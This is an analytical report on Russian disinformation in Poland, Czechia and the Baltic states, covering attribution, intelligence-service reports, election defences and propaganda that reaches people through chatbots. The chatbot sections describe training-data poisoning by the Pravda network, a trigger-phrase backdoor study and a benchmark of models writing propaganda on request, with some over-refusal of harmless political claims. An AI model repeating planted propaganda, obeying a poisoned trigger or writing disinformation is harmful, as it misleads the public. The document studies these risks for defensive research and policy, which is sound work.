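Some of the best evidence of who is behind a campaign comes from outside its texts. On 27 March 2024 Czechia sanctioned Voice of Europe, a news site based in Prague, and two pro-Kremlin Ukrainian politicians, Viktor Medvedchuk and Artem Marchevskyi. The Czech counter-intelligence service, BIS, said the network had Russian financing (The Moscow Times, 2024). Czech media, citing intelligence sources, wrote that the site had paid politicians from Germany, France, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands and Hungary. Der Spiegel reported that the money was handed over in cash at covert meetings in Prague or sent through cryptocurrency exchanges (summarised in Vock, 2024).

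The company's records named a Polish citizen as its only director. Czech counter-intelligence believed Marchevskyi actually ran the site on Medvedchuk's instructions, according to The Kyiv Independent. On the day of the Czech announcement, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) searched homes and businesses in Warsaw and Tychy. It seized €48,500 and $36,000 in cash, as well as phones and computer data. Babel's *Did you think Victor Medvedchuk was done* connects the addresses to a courier's route.

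None of this evidence, including the courier, the cash and the nominal director, could have come from reading the articles. The site carried politicians' calls to stop aid to Ukraine, which many politicians make without being paid. Investigators could have found the same evidence even if a language model had written everything on the site.

However, the public has seen little of the proof. Marchevskyi, who left Czechia, denied paying any politician and said his lawyers were preparing to challenge the sanctions. The site's Facebook page and YouTube channel stopped posting, but on 12 April the site published Medvedchuk's reply. The EU's own sanctions, imposed on 27 May, extended the restrictions to the whole bloc, according to Euromaidan Press' *EU imposes sanctions on Russian propaganda arm Voice of Europe* (2024).

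A criminal trial can reveal more about who is behind a campaign. The *Annual Review 2025–2026* (2026) of KAPO, Estonia's Internal Security Service, draws on public hearings in the case of Svetlana Burceva, a journalist sentenced to six years. An editor at the Russian outlet Baltnews gave her assignments and specified the tone. A reserve officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, used messaging apps to order an analysis of Europe's "deindustrialisation" from her and promised to pay for it, but she never finished it. Burceva appealed to the Supreme Court in November 2025.

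A language model could now write that analysis in a minute, so the officer would have no reason to send anyone an incriminating message. AI probably won't remove all such evidence, because KAPO finds that propaganda works better when it comes from local people, and they have to be recruited somehow. Fake accounts also need phone numbers. KAPO describes a Ukrainian resident of Estonia who bought anonymous SIM cards for the FSB, which used the numbers to open messaging accounts for other operations. Estonia expelled him.

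### What the services publish, and what they hold back

Two services in Estonia publish yearly reports, as do three in Latvia, including military intelligence. Lithuania's two services publish a joint one, and BIS publishes one in Czechia. In Poland the public hears mostly from ministers, the services' spokesman and NASK.

The 2026 editions treat AI mainly as a way to produce more propaganda for less money. SAB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, says Russian operators increasingly use AI to tailor material to its audience, and that AI can lower the cost of producing it in other languages. KAPO describes automatic translation and amplification. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) gives more space to leaks of sensitive data and to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. CZ Defence's *BIS Annual Report Reveals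 How Russia Is Changing Its Tactics* (2026), which covers the Czech report, highlights new ways of recruiting people for specific tasks.

In these passages, only the Lithuanian services tie AI to a particular campaign. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) says automated accounts spread AI-generated images mocking the Baltic states' departure from BRELL, the electricity system they had shared with Russia and Belarus. It does not give the number of accounts or views. Its chapter on cyberattacks says AI helps attackers write grammatically correct, convincing text, so these services, at least, do not expect bad grammar to give an attacker away.

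The reports also give fact-checkers something to cite. BECID's *Russia Is "Not Interested" in Lithuania* (2026) uses Lithuanian intelligence assessments to rebut the claim that Russia poses no threat to the country. The underlying evidence stays secret, so the rebuttal relies on readers trusting the services.

SAB says its public reports contain only part of what the government receives, and the Latvian State Security Service, VDD (2026), describes its countermeasures only as far as secrecy allows. Publishing evidence can expose an informant or an intercepted channel that may be more useful later than public proof is now. When the Czech cabinet sanctioned Voice of Europe, the prime minister, Petr Fiala, gave no further details, according to Polskie Radio's *Czech counterintelligence uncovers Russian influence network targeting EU elections*. Much of the remaining detail came from newspapers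 that had seen BIS documents, as Sybera (2024) reported in *Czech spy agency says pro-Kremlin media ring targets European Parliament elections*. Several countries' services had worked on the case, and a service can't normally publish what a partner gave it in confidence.

Investigators who publish their methods have a milder version of the same problem. DFRLab showed exactly how it searched for stray Cyrillic, so other researchers can repeat the work, but the next operator can also run the same search before publishing.

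### Eight minutes at the Polish Press Agency

Security services can establish that a story is false much faster than they can establish who planted it. At 2.00 p.m. on 31 May 2024, the website of PAP, Poland's state news agency, carried a false report that the country would call up 200,000 citizens and send them to Ukraine. PAP removed it eight minutes later, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization*. The report appeared again at 2.20 p.m., according to Notes from Poland's *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine* (2024), and PAP withdrew it a second time. The intruders evidently still had access after the first deletion.

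PAP could deny the story at once because it knew that none of its staff had written it. By 3.26 p.m. Warsaw time, Bloomberg Law's *Poland Suspects Russia Behind False PAP Story on Mobilization* (2024) was reporting that Polish intelligence suspected a Russian cyberattack, so officials had taken less than an hour and a half to name Russia as a suspect. The services' spokesman used the word "probable", while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attack illustrated Russia's strategy of destabilisation. PAP (2024) reported that when prosecutors later opened a case, their suspects were still "undetermined" people who had worked with or for foreign intelligence.

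The Associated Press called the dispatch unprofessional-looking in a report carried by The Independent. A language model would have fixed that, but the dispatch was dangerous because it appeared on PAP's own website. This also made the denial effective, since PAP could delete the original and reach the newsrooms that had received it. Euronews had no such control over the forged video of dead NATO soldiers in Latvia, because other people's accounts were spreading it.

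### Warning people beforehand

Latvia's SAB published a notice on 2 September 2025 that Moscow and Minsk were using their upcoming military exercise, Zapad-2025, for psychological pressure. Services can prepare for exercises and elections because the dates are known in advance, but stray drones come without warning. After Ukrainian drones crashed in Latvia and Estonia on 25 March 2026, the Latvian defence ministry issued its warning of a coordinated Russian information operation by early April, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Lithuanian Armed Forces say Russia steps up information operations* (2026), but the campaign was already under way by then.

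Easily generated text should weaken prebunking less than debunking, because a campaign's themes change more slowly than its posts. The Lithuanian services found that the BRELL campaign adapted four standing claims: that Lithuania takes orders from the EU and the US, that it provokes Russia, that hostility to Russia ruins Lithuania's economy, and that the Soviet era did more good than harm. An operator can generate thousands of posts from these claims, but one warning can cover most of them. The services do not appear to have measured whether such warnings change what people believe.

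Public warnings about a campaign can also spread it. KAPO says cheap Telegram campaigns in 2025, including bomb threats and attacks on the local community in Narva, were meant to unsettle Estonia. It says the adversary counts mainstream media coverage as a success.

### Accusing the wrong people

The head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, Kaupo Rosin, writes in his foreword that "not every event reflects a cunning plan" by the Kremlin. Russia has itself made a hasty accusation. KAPO reports that the Russian foreign ministry sent Estonia a diplomatic note alleging that someone had splashed red paint on 40 war graves at a Tallinn military cemetery, but an expert identified the substance as algae.

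Mistakes do more harm to a democratic government, especially when the people it accuses are its own citizens. The Lithuanian services say Russia increasingly disguises its messages as domestic opinion. If so, genuine and paid critics may write the same sentences, and comparing those sentences will not tell them apart. According to Espreso's *Inside Poland's pro-Kremlin network*, Gazeta Wyborcza revealed in April 2025 that ABW had received a list of 25 people allegedly spreading Kremlin propaganda, including contributors to a nationalist weekly. Some of them may have had Russian help, but publishing pro-Russian opinions is not evidence of it, and an innocent person on such a list has no obvious way to get off it.

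To avoid this, the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *New Wave of Russian Disinformation Against Poland in 2026* (2026) studies how narratives spread without assigning intent to individual users or identifying specific operations, though its title still calls the whole wave Russian. Michał Marek of NASK was more exact in a May 2026 interview, summarised in Polskie Radio's *Russian fake fact-checking sites help spread Kremlin lies, Polish expert says* (2026), when he said that a group of fake fact-checking sites was "likely" linked to Russian intelligence.

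A government does not have to name a sponsor to warn the public. In the case of Prawilne Polki, the spokesman could have said that an account had changed its name, language and subject in one day and that the women in its videos did not exist. Anyone could have checked both statements, and they would have been true even if the operator was a Pole who wanted to leave the EU.

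## What can be done about propaganda that reaches people through chatbots?

Whoever ran the Polexit account on TikTok wanted people to watch it, while the Pravda network publishes far more and hardly anyone reads it. One German-language site published 1,687 articles on 24 June 2023, according to Le Courrier de France's *Ce réseau russe publie des milliers d'articles que presque personne ne lit* (2026). VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, mapped 193 of the network's sites and named the network Portal Kombat.

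The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* estimates that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. NewsGuard, a US company that rates news websites, counted 370 sites in the network in April 2026, 286 of them active, according to BB.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026). The Decoder, a German technology site, reports that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. All the editions, including the Polish, Czech and Baltic ones, contain almost no original writing, and the operators often use machine translation.

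### Training data and web search

Propaganda that nobody reads can still reach people if a chatbot repeats it. Developers train language models on billions of web pages. A model learns the phrasing and claims of those pages, and it can memorise a text that appears many times. A chatbot with web search can also read a handful of pages and write an answer that links to them. Developers can remove a domain from the chatbot's search results at once, but text that a model learned in training stays in the model until they retrain it.

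DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use to train models and that adds about two billion items a month. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of those had been added in a single month, they would have made up about one in 50,000 of that month's items. Developers also filter the text before training, so an article in the archive may never be used to train a model.

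DFRLab tested what Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B had learned by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and letting it write the rest. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce articles from a Doppelganger site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. A large model can therefore memorise state propaganda, but it is still unknown whether any model has learned from the Pravda network.

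DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model by training it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's account of the war in Ukraine is probably much harder, because its training data includes a great deal about the war from all sides.

### Why some languages are more exposed

The same amount of propaganda makes up a larger share of the training text in a small language than in a large one. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages built by the Latvian company Tilde, and lists how much text it was trained on in tokens (words or parts of words). The last column shows what share 100,000 propaganda articles of 500 tokens each, an invented number, would make up in each language.

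| Language | Text used, billions of tokens | 100,000 articles as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 | 0.01% |
| Polish | 99.1 | 0.05% |
| Russian | 77.5 | 0.06% |
| Czech | 44.6 | 0.11% |
| Lithuanian | 18.0 | 0.28% |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 0.32% |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 0.51% |

The web holds much more English than Tilde used, so the real gap is wider. But the number of reliable pages on a subject probably matters more than the size of the language. A chatbot that searches for news of the war will find thousands of reliable pages. If someone asks it about an invented incident in a small Latvian town, the only pages about it may belong to the people who invented it, a situation researchers call a data void.

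There is plenty of text in Russian, but Bergmanis and colleagues point out that publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison in Russia, so Russian-language pages on the subject lean heavily in favour of the war. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* which found that models rate governments more favourably when asked in the national language of a country with tight media control. Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia may therefore get worse answers than their neighbours from the same chatbot.

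### Tests in Latvian, Russian and Estonian

The only Latvian-language test with easily found results is small. For Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists put four questions in Latvian and in Russian to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. The questions covered Kremlin themes, such as the treatment of Russian speakers and the supposed return of fascism. All the chatbots except Gemini linked to Kremlin outlets or sites that spread Kremlin narratives. Grok linked to 25 such sources, most in its Russian answers.

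The text of the answers was better than the links. All five chatbots said there was no evidence that fascism was returning, though several cited Sputnik, the Pravda network or the Russian foreign ministry in the same answer. The worst lapse was in Russian, where Claude described the Soviet occupation as events related to the Baltic states' "accession" to the USSR, before adding that most of the world considers it an occupation. A reader who follows the links still gets the propaganda, and the chatbot's citation gives it some credibility. The test covered only 40 answers, so the ranking of the five could easily change in a second run.

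A journalist from the Estonian newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT about pro-Kremlin figures, and it repeatedly cited the Russian state agency TASS (Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*). TTJA blocked TASS's site in 2022, but a national block does not stop chatbots, because they fetch pages through their developers' servers.

The Institute of the Estonian Language ran a much larger test in 2026, which The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes. It asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages. The questions covered 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5, for a balanced answer. Anthropic's models came top, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2 out of 100. Experts from Propastop validated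 the scoring, which reduces but does not remove the risk that Claude Opus 4.5 favoured models like itself.

Trabucchi reports in *European AI and the propaganda test* that all four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%, and that the company came 47th of 60. At least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik. The models had no web access during the test, so the references must have come from their training data. This is the best sign in the region that propaganda reaching chatbots through training data matters, although it tells us little about the Pravda network.

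No comparable test seems to exist in Polish, Czech or Lithuanian. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether chatbots answer differently depending on the language of the question. Euronews reports that language mattered in a January 2026 study by the Policy Genome project, which put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to Western, Russian and Chinese models. The project's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, writes that the Russian company Yandex's assistant, Alice, told a Russian-speaking user that Ukraine had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged.

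The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly one answer in five cited Russian state-controlled outlets, and the language of the prompt made little difference, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources in responses*. But large newsrooms cover the war in Ukraine in all five languages, so the result may not hold for Latvian.

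### Grooming or a shortage of good sources?

The idea that Russia is deliberately feeding propaganda to chatbots became widely known in early 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that popularised the term "LLM grooming", warned that the Pravda network's content was probably flooding training data. In March NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

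Researchers in Manchester and Bern offered another explanation, that propaganda gets into chatbots' answers mainly where good information is missing. Riddle, a site on Russian politics, presents this explanation alongside ISD's results. The results fit it, since questions about NATO or peace talks drew many more pro-Kremlin links than questions about Ukrainian refugees.

NewsGuard's test can show that chatbots repeat certain lies when asked about them, but not where the chatbots got those lies, because the Pravda network copies its stories from state media and Telegram channels that chatbots may also draw on. It also doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter lies, since NewsGuard chose only false stories. Tests with broader questions come closer to ordinary use, but they can't show why anyone built the network, and a low rate of repeated lies today doesn't rule out a higher one once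 newer models have trained on the network's articles.

The evidence of the operators' intent comes from the network's behaviour. Millions of articles without readers need an explanation, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the operators want to shape models' answers, citing the English site's sitemap, a file that lists the pages for automated visitors. But ordinary news sites have sitemaps too, and someone who only wanted to fill Google's results, or to replace Sputnik after the EU sanctioned it, might have built much the same network.

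Both explanations seem to apply in a study that Demos, a British think tank, published in July 2026. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. All five cited the foundation favourably at least once. Of the answers, 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way, 16.6% repeated them or treated the foundation's work as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

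The claims were lurid, for example that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and few serious outlets would have written about them. The foundation that invented them had also published the only detailed pages about them. Demos also found hundreds of technical details that helped the pages look legitimate to a machine. The figures may overstate or understate how well today's chatbots perform, because some of the models were old or small. OpenAI said it had retired its model that Demos tested, and that only developers had been able to use it.

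A better test would ask a chatbot the same question in Latvian before and after a reliable newsroom publishes on the subject. If the Kremlin links then disappeared, a shortage of reliable sources would be the main reason they had appeared. Nobody seems to have run this test, though it would take few resources.

### Models that write propaganda on request

A model that answers questions accurately may still write propaganda for an operator who asks. Quelle and colleagues built InfoOps Bench, released in July 2026, to measure this. Every week their software collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, extracts harmful claims and discards those that a fact-checking model finds true. It then asks 17 models from eight companies to write posts supporting 50 of the claims. The requests use four wordings, ranging from a bare request for a social media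 post to one that asks the model to act as a news influencer or campaigner.

Another model judges whether each post weakens, keeps or worsens the claim. The integrity score is the share of answers that neither keep nor worsen it. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 44.5% of requests but never added new falsehoods, while the Ministral models embellished the claim in more than 60% of their answers. One of them added that laboratories were turning deadly pathogens into weapons.

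Many of the safest models also declined to write posts about harmless political claims, so their high scores partly reflect a tendency to refuse political requests in general. The scores also matter less for a determined operator than for a careless one, because a determined operator can choose the most compliant model. Even Mistral's smallest model in the test, with three billion parameters, complied with more than 87% of requests, and it is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

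### Which existing methods reach a chatbot?

Reporting content to a platform does not help much with chatbots. A chatbot's answer is private and may differ for the next user, so NASK's analysts have no public post to archive and report. They could send a developer a list of domains to exclude, but there is no standard procedure for this.

National block lists can also be used to filter the text that language models are trained on, though they were not made for this purpose. Tilde removed the sites that NEPLP had blocked in Latvia, the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions from its training text in every language. The developers still found strongly anti-Ukrainian material in Russian, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, about 5% of the total.

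Bergmanis and colleagues say they know of no earlier model that used such a filter. They admit that it may have removed genuine public discussion, and they have not tested whether the finished model repeats less propaganda. Any mistake in the list also affects the model. For example, a model trained without the history sites that NEPLP blocked in July would reflect the regulator's judgement without its users knowing.

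Fact-checks can reach chatbots if crawlers can read them. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese propaganda sites, because the sites loaded articles with scripts, which the crawler does not run. Fact-checks published the same way will be missing from the archive too. Plain pages, a sitemap and a machine-readable verdict are inexpensive ways to help crawlers read fact-checks.

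Copyright law may work against these efforts. EU law lets publishers reserve their work against automated mining, and developers must respect the reservation. A newspaper in Vilnius has good commercial reasons to use that right, while propaganda sites encourage crawling. Each reliable publisher that opts out raises the share of propaganda in the text developers can still use.

The gaps also complicate the advice that fact-checkers should ignore fakes without an audience, because if they publish nothing, a chatbot can find only the fake. A newsroom could publish a short check without promoting it, but nobody has yet measured whether that changes chatbots' answers.

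Volunteers can also correct Wikipedia articles and remove links to propaganda sites, which helps both readers and the chatbots that often cite Wikipedia. Re:Baltica found that an article ChatGPT used contained Kremlin claims about discrimination against Russian speakers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia's sources.

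### Chatbots under the DSA

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function was far above the user threshold for the act's strictest rules. Virkkunen hoped to finish the procedure by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August, when it classed it as a very large online search engine, which has the same systemic-risk duties as a very large online platform. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), so the extra duties do not yet apply.

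ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The act already covers Grok as part of X. A separate service such as Mistral's Le Chat would come under the stricter rules only if it passed the same user threshold as ChatGPT, however badly its models do in the Estonian test.

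Propaganda from sanctioned sites in ChatGPT's answers is an obvious subject for OpenAI's first risk assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service. One is probably how the rules for search engines apply to answers ChatGPT gives without searching. The DSA's procedure for reporting illegal content was written for services that host what users post, so trusted flaggers may gain little from the designation.

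In *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) called for EU law to require audits of training data by outside companies, with Commission penalties for developers who do not comply. It also wanted quick channels between developers and governments when an incident occurs, and it wanted the Digital Services Act (DSA) to spell out what developers must do about their models' answers, though it wrongly assumed that OpenAI was already a very large online platform (VLOP) under the act.

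The Institute of the Estonian Language has put pressure on developers in another way. It publishes models' scores and the underlying data on its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so a ministry or school can check a model before buying it. Auditing training data would be harder. DFRLab could search Common Crawl because it is public, but the large developers do not publish what they train on.

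## Did the defences hold in the elections of 2025 and 2026?

Institutions in the region used most of these methods together in three recent national elections. Poland elected a president in two rounds, on 18 May and 1 June 2025, Czechia elected its lower house on 3 and 4 October 2025, and Latvia elected its parliament on 3 October 2026. Romania's constitutional court had annulled a presidential vote in December 2024, but no court annulled any of these three elections. It is hard to say how much the defences contributed to that.

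### Poland, May and June 2025

Poland prepared the most visibly. The digital affairs ministry ran the Parasol Wyborczy (Election Umbrella) programme, which offered campaign staff security training, while NASK's analysts monitored social media. In early April hackers attacked the computer systems of Civic Platform, Prime Minister Donald Tusk's party, and two days before the first round pro-Russian hackers flooded the party's websites with traffic. Operation Overload posted its warnings about Ukrainian refugees, some with AI-generated narration, and X left up deepfakes of Civic Platform's candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski.

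In the most awkward case, which had little to do with Russia, NASK announced on 14 May, four days before the vote, that it had found political adverts on Facebook that might have foreign funding. The accounts behind them had spent more in a week than any candidate's committee. Most of the adverts favoured Trzaskowski, the pro-EU candidate. The news portal Wirtualna Polska linked them to a Polish campaign group, Akcja Demokracja, and a company registered in Vienna. Meta said it had found no foreign interference.

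Trzaskowski lost to Karol Nawrocki by 49.11% to 50.89%. The dispute that followed was about polling stations where officials had swapped the two candidates' vote totals. The Supreme Court confirmed the result on 1 July, but its review covered the conduct of the vote and not what voters had seen online. Evidence on online content comes from NASK's own counts, which leave out response times, and from a report by monitoring organisations.

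### Czechia, October 2025

Czechs abroad could vote by post for the first time, which made postal voting an obvious target for fraud allegations. The telecommunications office, ČTÚ, still lacked full powers under the Digital Services Act.

The best-known finding came from Online Risk Labs, a Czech research group. A few days before the vote, it reported close to 300 anonymous TikTok accounts that spread pro-Russian messages, promoted anti-establishment parties and boosted each other's videos. It estimated that together they drew 5 to 10 million views a week, in a country of fewer than 11 million people. This left TikTok and regulators little time to act. Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI material in the campaign, or an official review as detailed as NASK's.

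Andrej Babiš's party ANO won comfortably, as the polls had predicted. Freedom and Direct Democracy (SPD) had been polling in double figures but got less than 8%, though it still joined the government. Stačilo! missed the 5% threshold for seats.

### Latvia, October 2026

Latvia had its rules on deepfakes and automated accounts in place. The security service, the police, the anti-corruption bureau and the armed forces spent the last week on heightened alert, and NATO allies increased their surveillance of Latvian airspace and waters, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian agencies step up election security* (2026). The public broadcaster LSM did some prebunking by warning voters about false claims from the 2024 European elections, such as a Spanish story that polling staff were hiding one party's ballot papers (Daily Baltic, *False claims about voting may target Latvian voters on election day*,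 2026).

By 9 a.m. on election day, Latvia's State Security Service (VDD) had received 13 reports of possible illegal activity but had not confirmed any wrongdoing. It had also found several suspected attempts to spread disinformation about the election and about parties that support Ukraine, and was still assessing whether Russia was involved, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian security service checks reports of vote buying* (2026). Some of its checks continued after the vote, according to nra.lv's *VDD turpina pārbaudi par atsevišķiem iespējamiem pārkāpumiem saistībā ar vēlēšanām* (2026).

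Journalists and researchers saw more activity than VDD's statements suggest. The television programme De facto searched Russian state media, pro-Kremlin websites and social networks from the month before the vote for mentions of the top three candidates on every list. Baltica's *Elezioni in Lettonia* (2026), an Italian-language account of the investigation, reports that Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs was mentioned most often, usually in connection with the transit of Russian grain. The outlets covered the list Sovereign Power/Young Latvians most favourably. EK Strategies, a group that studies Russian disinformation, named that list as the pro-Kremlin networks' first choice, though the group's director stressed that this did not mean the networks were funding it.

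VDD had said that it saw no significant, systematic effort to help a particular party. Both findings can be right, because VDD was looking for unlawful interference and EK Strategies was describing editorial preference. Kanev (2026), in *Baltic export*, identified the Riga station chief of Russia's foreign intelligence service and a Kremlin official who handles the Baltic states.

Some of the false claims came from inside Latvia. Fact-checkers at Re:Check found that claims of stolen votes were less common than in some earlier elections, though one blogger said officials could see how people had voted (Daily Baltic's *Fact-checkers expose election myths and misleading claims in Latvia* (2026)). LA.LV's *Latvija ir neizdevusies valsts” un “bez Krievijas neizdzīvosim* describes the first study of foreign information manipulation in a Latvian parliamentary election, which began monitoring social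 media three months before the vote. The study concluded that Kremlin messages are so deeply rooted in part of Latvian society that they no longer need outside help to spread. If so, an intelligence service could correctly report little foreign activity while the messages circulated widely.

### Security fears in the Baltic election report

In October 2026, the London company Refute reported on Russia-linked campaigns around Estonia's presidential election in September and Latvia's parliamentary vote. According to Euronews' *Fake NATO deaths, Epstein claims and drones* (2026), Refute's main finding was that the campaigns focused less on candidates or the voting process than on the security issues shaping voters' decisions.

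The leading example is the forged Euronews video claiming that three NATO soldiers had been shot in Latvia. Latvia's armed forces denied the story on 14 August, the day it appeared on X (Paternoster, *Fake Euronews video invents deadly shooting by Ukrainian soldier at NATO exercise*, 2026). That was faster than in March, when the defence ministry took two days to warn of a Russian information operation after stray drones crashed in Latvia (RBC-Ukraine, *Latvia warns of large-scale Russian information operation targeting Baltic states*, 2026). The video still passed two million views. It might have spread further without the denial, but there is no way to check.

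It is debatable whether this campaign was aimed at elections. The video appeared seven weeks before the Latvian vote, and DFRLab thought the operation was meant to damage international trust in the Baltic states. Another of Refute's examples, the article that tied Estonia's president to Jeffrey Epstein, also accused the president of Lithuania, which was not holding an election. As of 24 August, Global Disinformation Index (2026) had found no significant foreign campaign aimed specifically at Estonia's presidential election. It pointed out that Estonians do not elect their president directly, which makes voters a less attractive target. An analyst who counts every hostile story published near an election will find more interference than one who counts only attempts to change the result.

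If Refute is right, Latvia's election defences were misdirected, because the deepfake offence covers candidates and the official warnings were about voting, while the most successful hoax was about soldiers. The hoax also played on fears that had real causes. The previous government fell in May over its handling of drone incursions. A Re:Baltica article carried by VSquare described that month's drone alerts, power cuts and Russian threats as a coincidence of unrelated events, not a single Russian operation.

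### What "held" could mean

Saying the defences held could mean that there were few incidents, that few people saw them, that they changed few minds, or that they changed few votes. The evidence is weaker for each of these than for the one before.

| | Poland 2025 | Czechia 2025 | Latvia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3,812 election-related reports by NASK, April to June | Close to 300 TikTok accounts | 13 reports to VDD by 9 a.m. on election day |
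| Reach | 654,100 views for seven Overload posts | 5 to 10 million TikTok views a week | More than 1.85 million people for one video |
| Change in belief | No published estimate | No published estimate | No published estimate |
| Change in votes | No published estimate | No published estimate | No published estimate |

The incident figures cannot be compared because they cover different kinds of incident. Most of the Polish reports concerned breaches of election silence, which Polish voters commit without Russian involvement, and the Latvian reports included suspected vote-buying.

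Reach figures are unreliable even for a single item. In August Polskie Radio gave 182,000 views for an English post of the NATO video and 52,000 for a Polish one, which falsely claimed that Polish soldiers were among the dead. Refute later put the reach at more than 1.85 million people, and Paternoster gave more than two million views. The numbers depend on the date, which copies the researchers found, and whether they counted views or people. None shows how many viewers could vote in Latvia.

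Counting corrections doesn't help much either. Before Estonia's local elections in October 2025, a website called EULosses displayed an invented running total of the EU's losses from sanctions on Russia. DFRLab's *Fabricated EU economic loss counter used to undermine sanctions support in Estonia* (2026) lists four debunks between July and 9 October, from NewsGuard, a volunteer media-literacy project, a Ukrainian news outlet and a Ukrainian counter-disinformation centre. Measured by published checks, those are four successes, but that measure doesn't show how many Estonian voters saw any of them.

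### Surveys of exposure and trust

The fullest recent survey in the region is Polish and came out a year after the election. In Fundacja Digital Poland's *Dezinformacja oczami Polaków* (2026), 77% of respondents said they had come across disinformation. When shown 30 false claims, 91% agreed with at least one, and about 19% agreed with half of them. On average, 34% agreed with each claim.

These figures are weaker evidence of Russian influence than they may seem. The most widely believed falsehoods were that electric cars catch fire more often than petrol ones (54%) and that genetically modified food is harmful (52%). Respondents had to agree with only one of 30 claims to be counted, and some people agree with almost anything a pollster reads out. Because every claim on the list was false, there was no way to identify those people. The 77% is a poor measure of exposure because people who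 believed a hoax would not report having met one, so a good media-literacy campaign could raise the figure.

48% of Poles get information from social media every day, but only 13% consider social media credible, compared with 28% for television. In a crisis, 34% would turn to television first and 16% to social media. So a false post with a million views on X probably does less damage than a false report on a trusted broadcaster would.

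NASK's managers concede in their foreword to the survey that research into how disinformation affects society does not always give clear answers, and they leave open whether seeing a single false item affects how people vote. Surveys that put the same questions to the same people before and after any of the three elections would start to answer this, but none seems to exist.

### Quiet elections and surprising ones

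The European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026) argues that Latvia stayed calm because it "came prepared". That may be true, but Latvia would also have been calm if Russia had made little effort, or if its effort had been as clumsy as much of Operation Overload. Outsiders do not know whether Russia made a serious attempt, so the calm alone does not show that Latvia's defences worked.

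Kulbergs's United List did far better than the polls had suggested. Daily Baltic's *Security concerns shape Latvia’s parliamentary election* (2026) put it at about 14%, narrowly ahead of the pro-Russian Sovereign Power list. United List won 35% of the vote, and Sovereign Power won 11.7%. The 14% may have been a share of everyone asked, including people who did not intend to vote. At Latvia's turnout of 51.79%, that would be about 27% of the votes, which still leaves eight points unexplained.

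If the pro-Russian list had instead jumped from 14% to 35%, many commentators would have taken the polling error itself as evidence of interference, as some did in Romania. An error of the same size in favour of a pro-Ukrainian prime minister does not raise that suspicion, but it is equally poor evidence for or against interference.

Kulbergs may have won for several reasons. He had been very active on social media, and during the campaign The Insider reported that the father of Sovereign Power's leader owned Russian businesses with links to military equipment. If Russian hoaxes did make Latvians more afraid, they may also have driven voters towards Kulbergs, who promised to be firm with Russia. In that case the hoaxes would have changed people's minds but hurt the party that pro-Kremlin outlets preferred.

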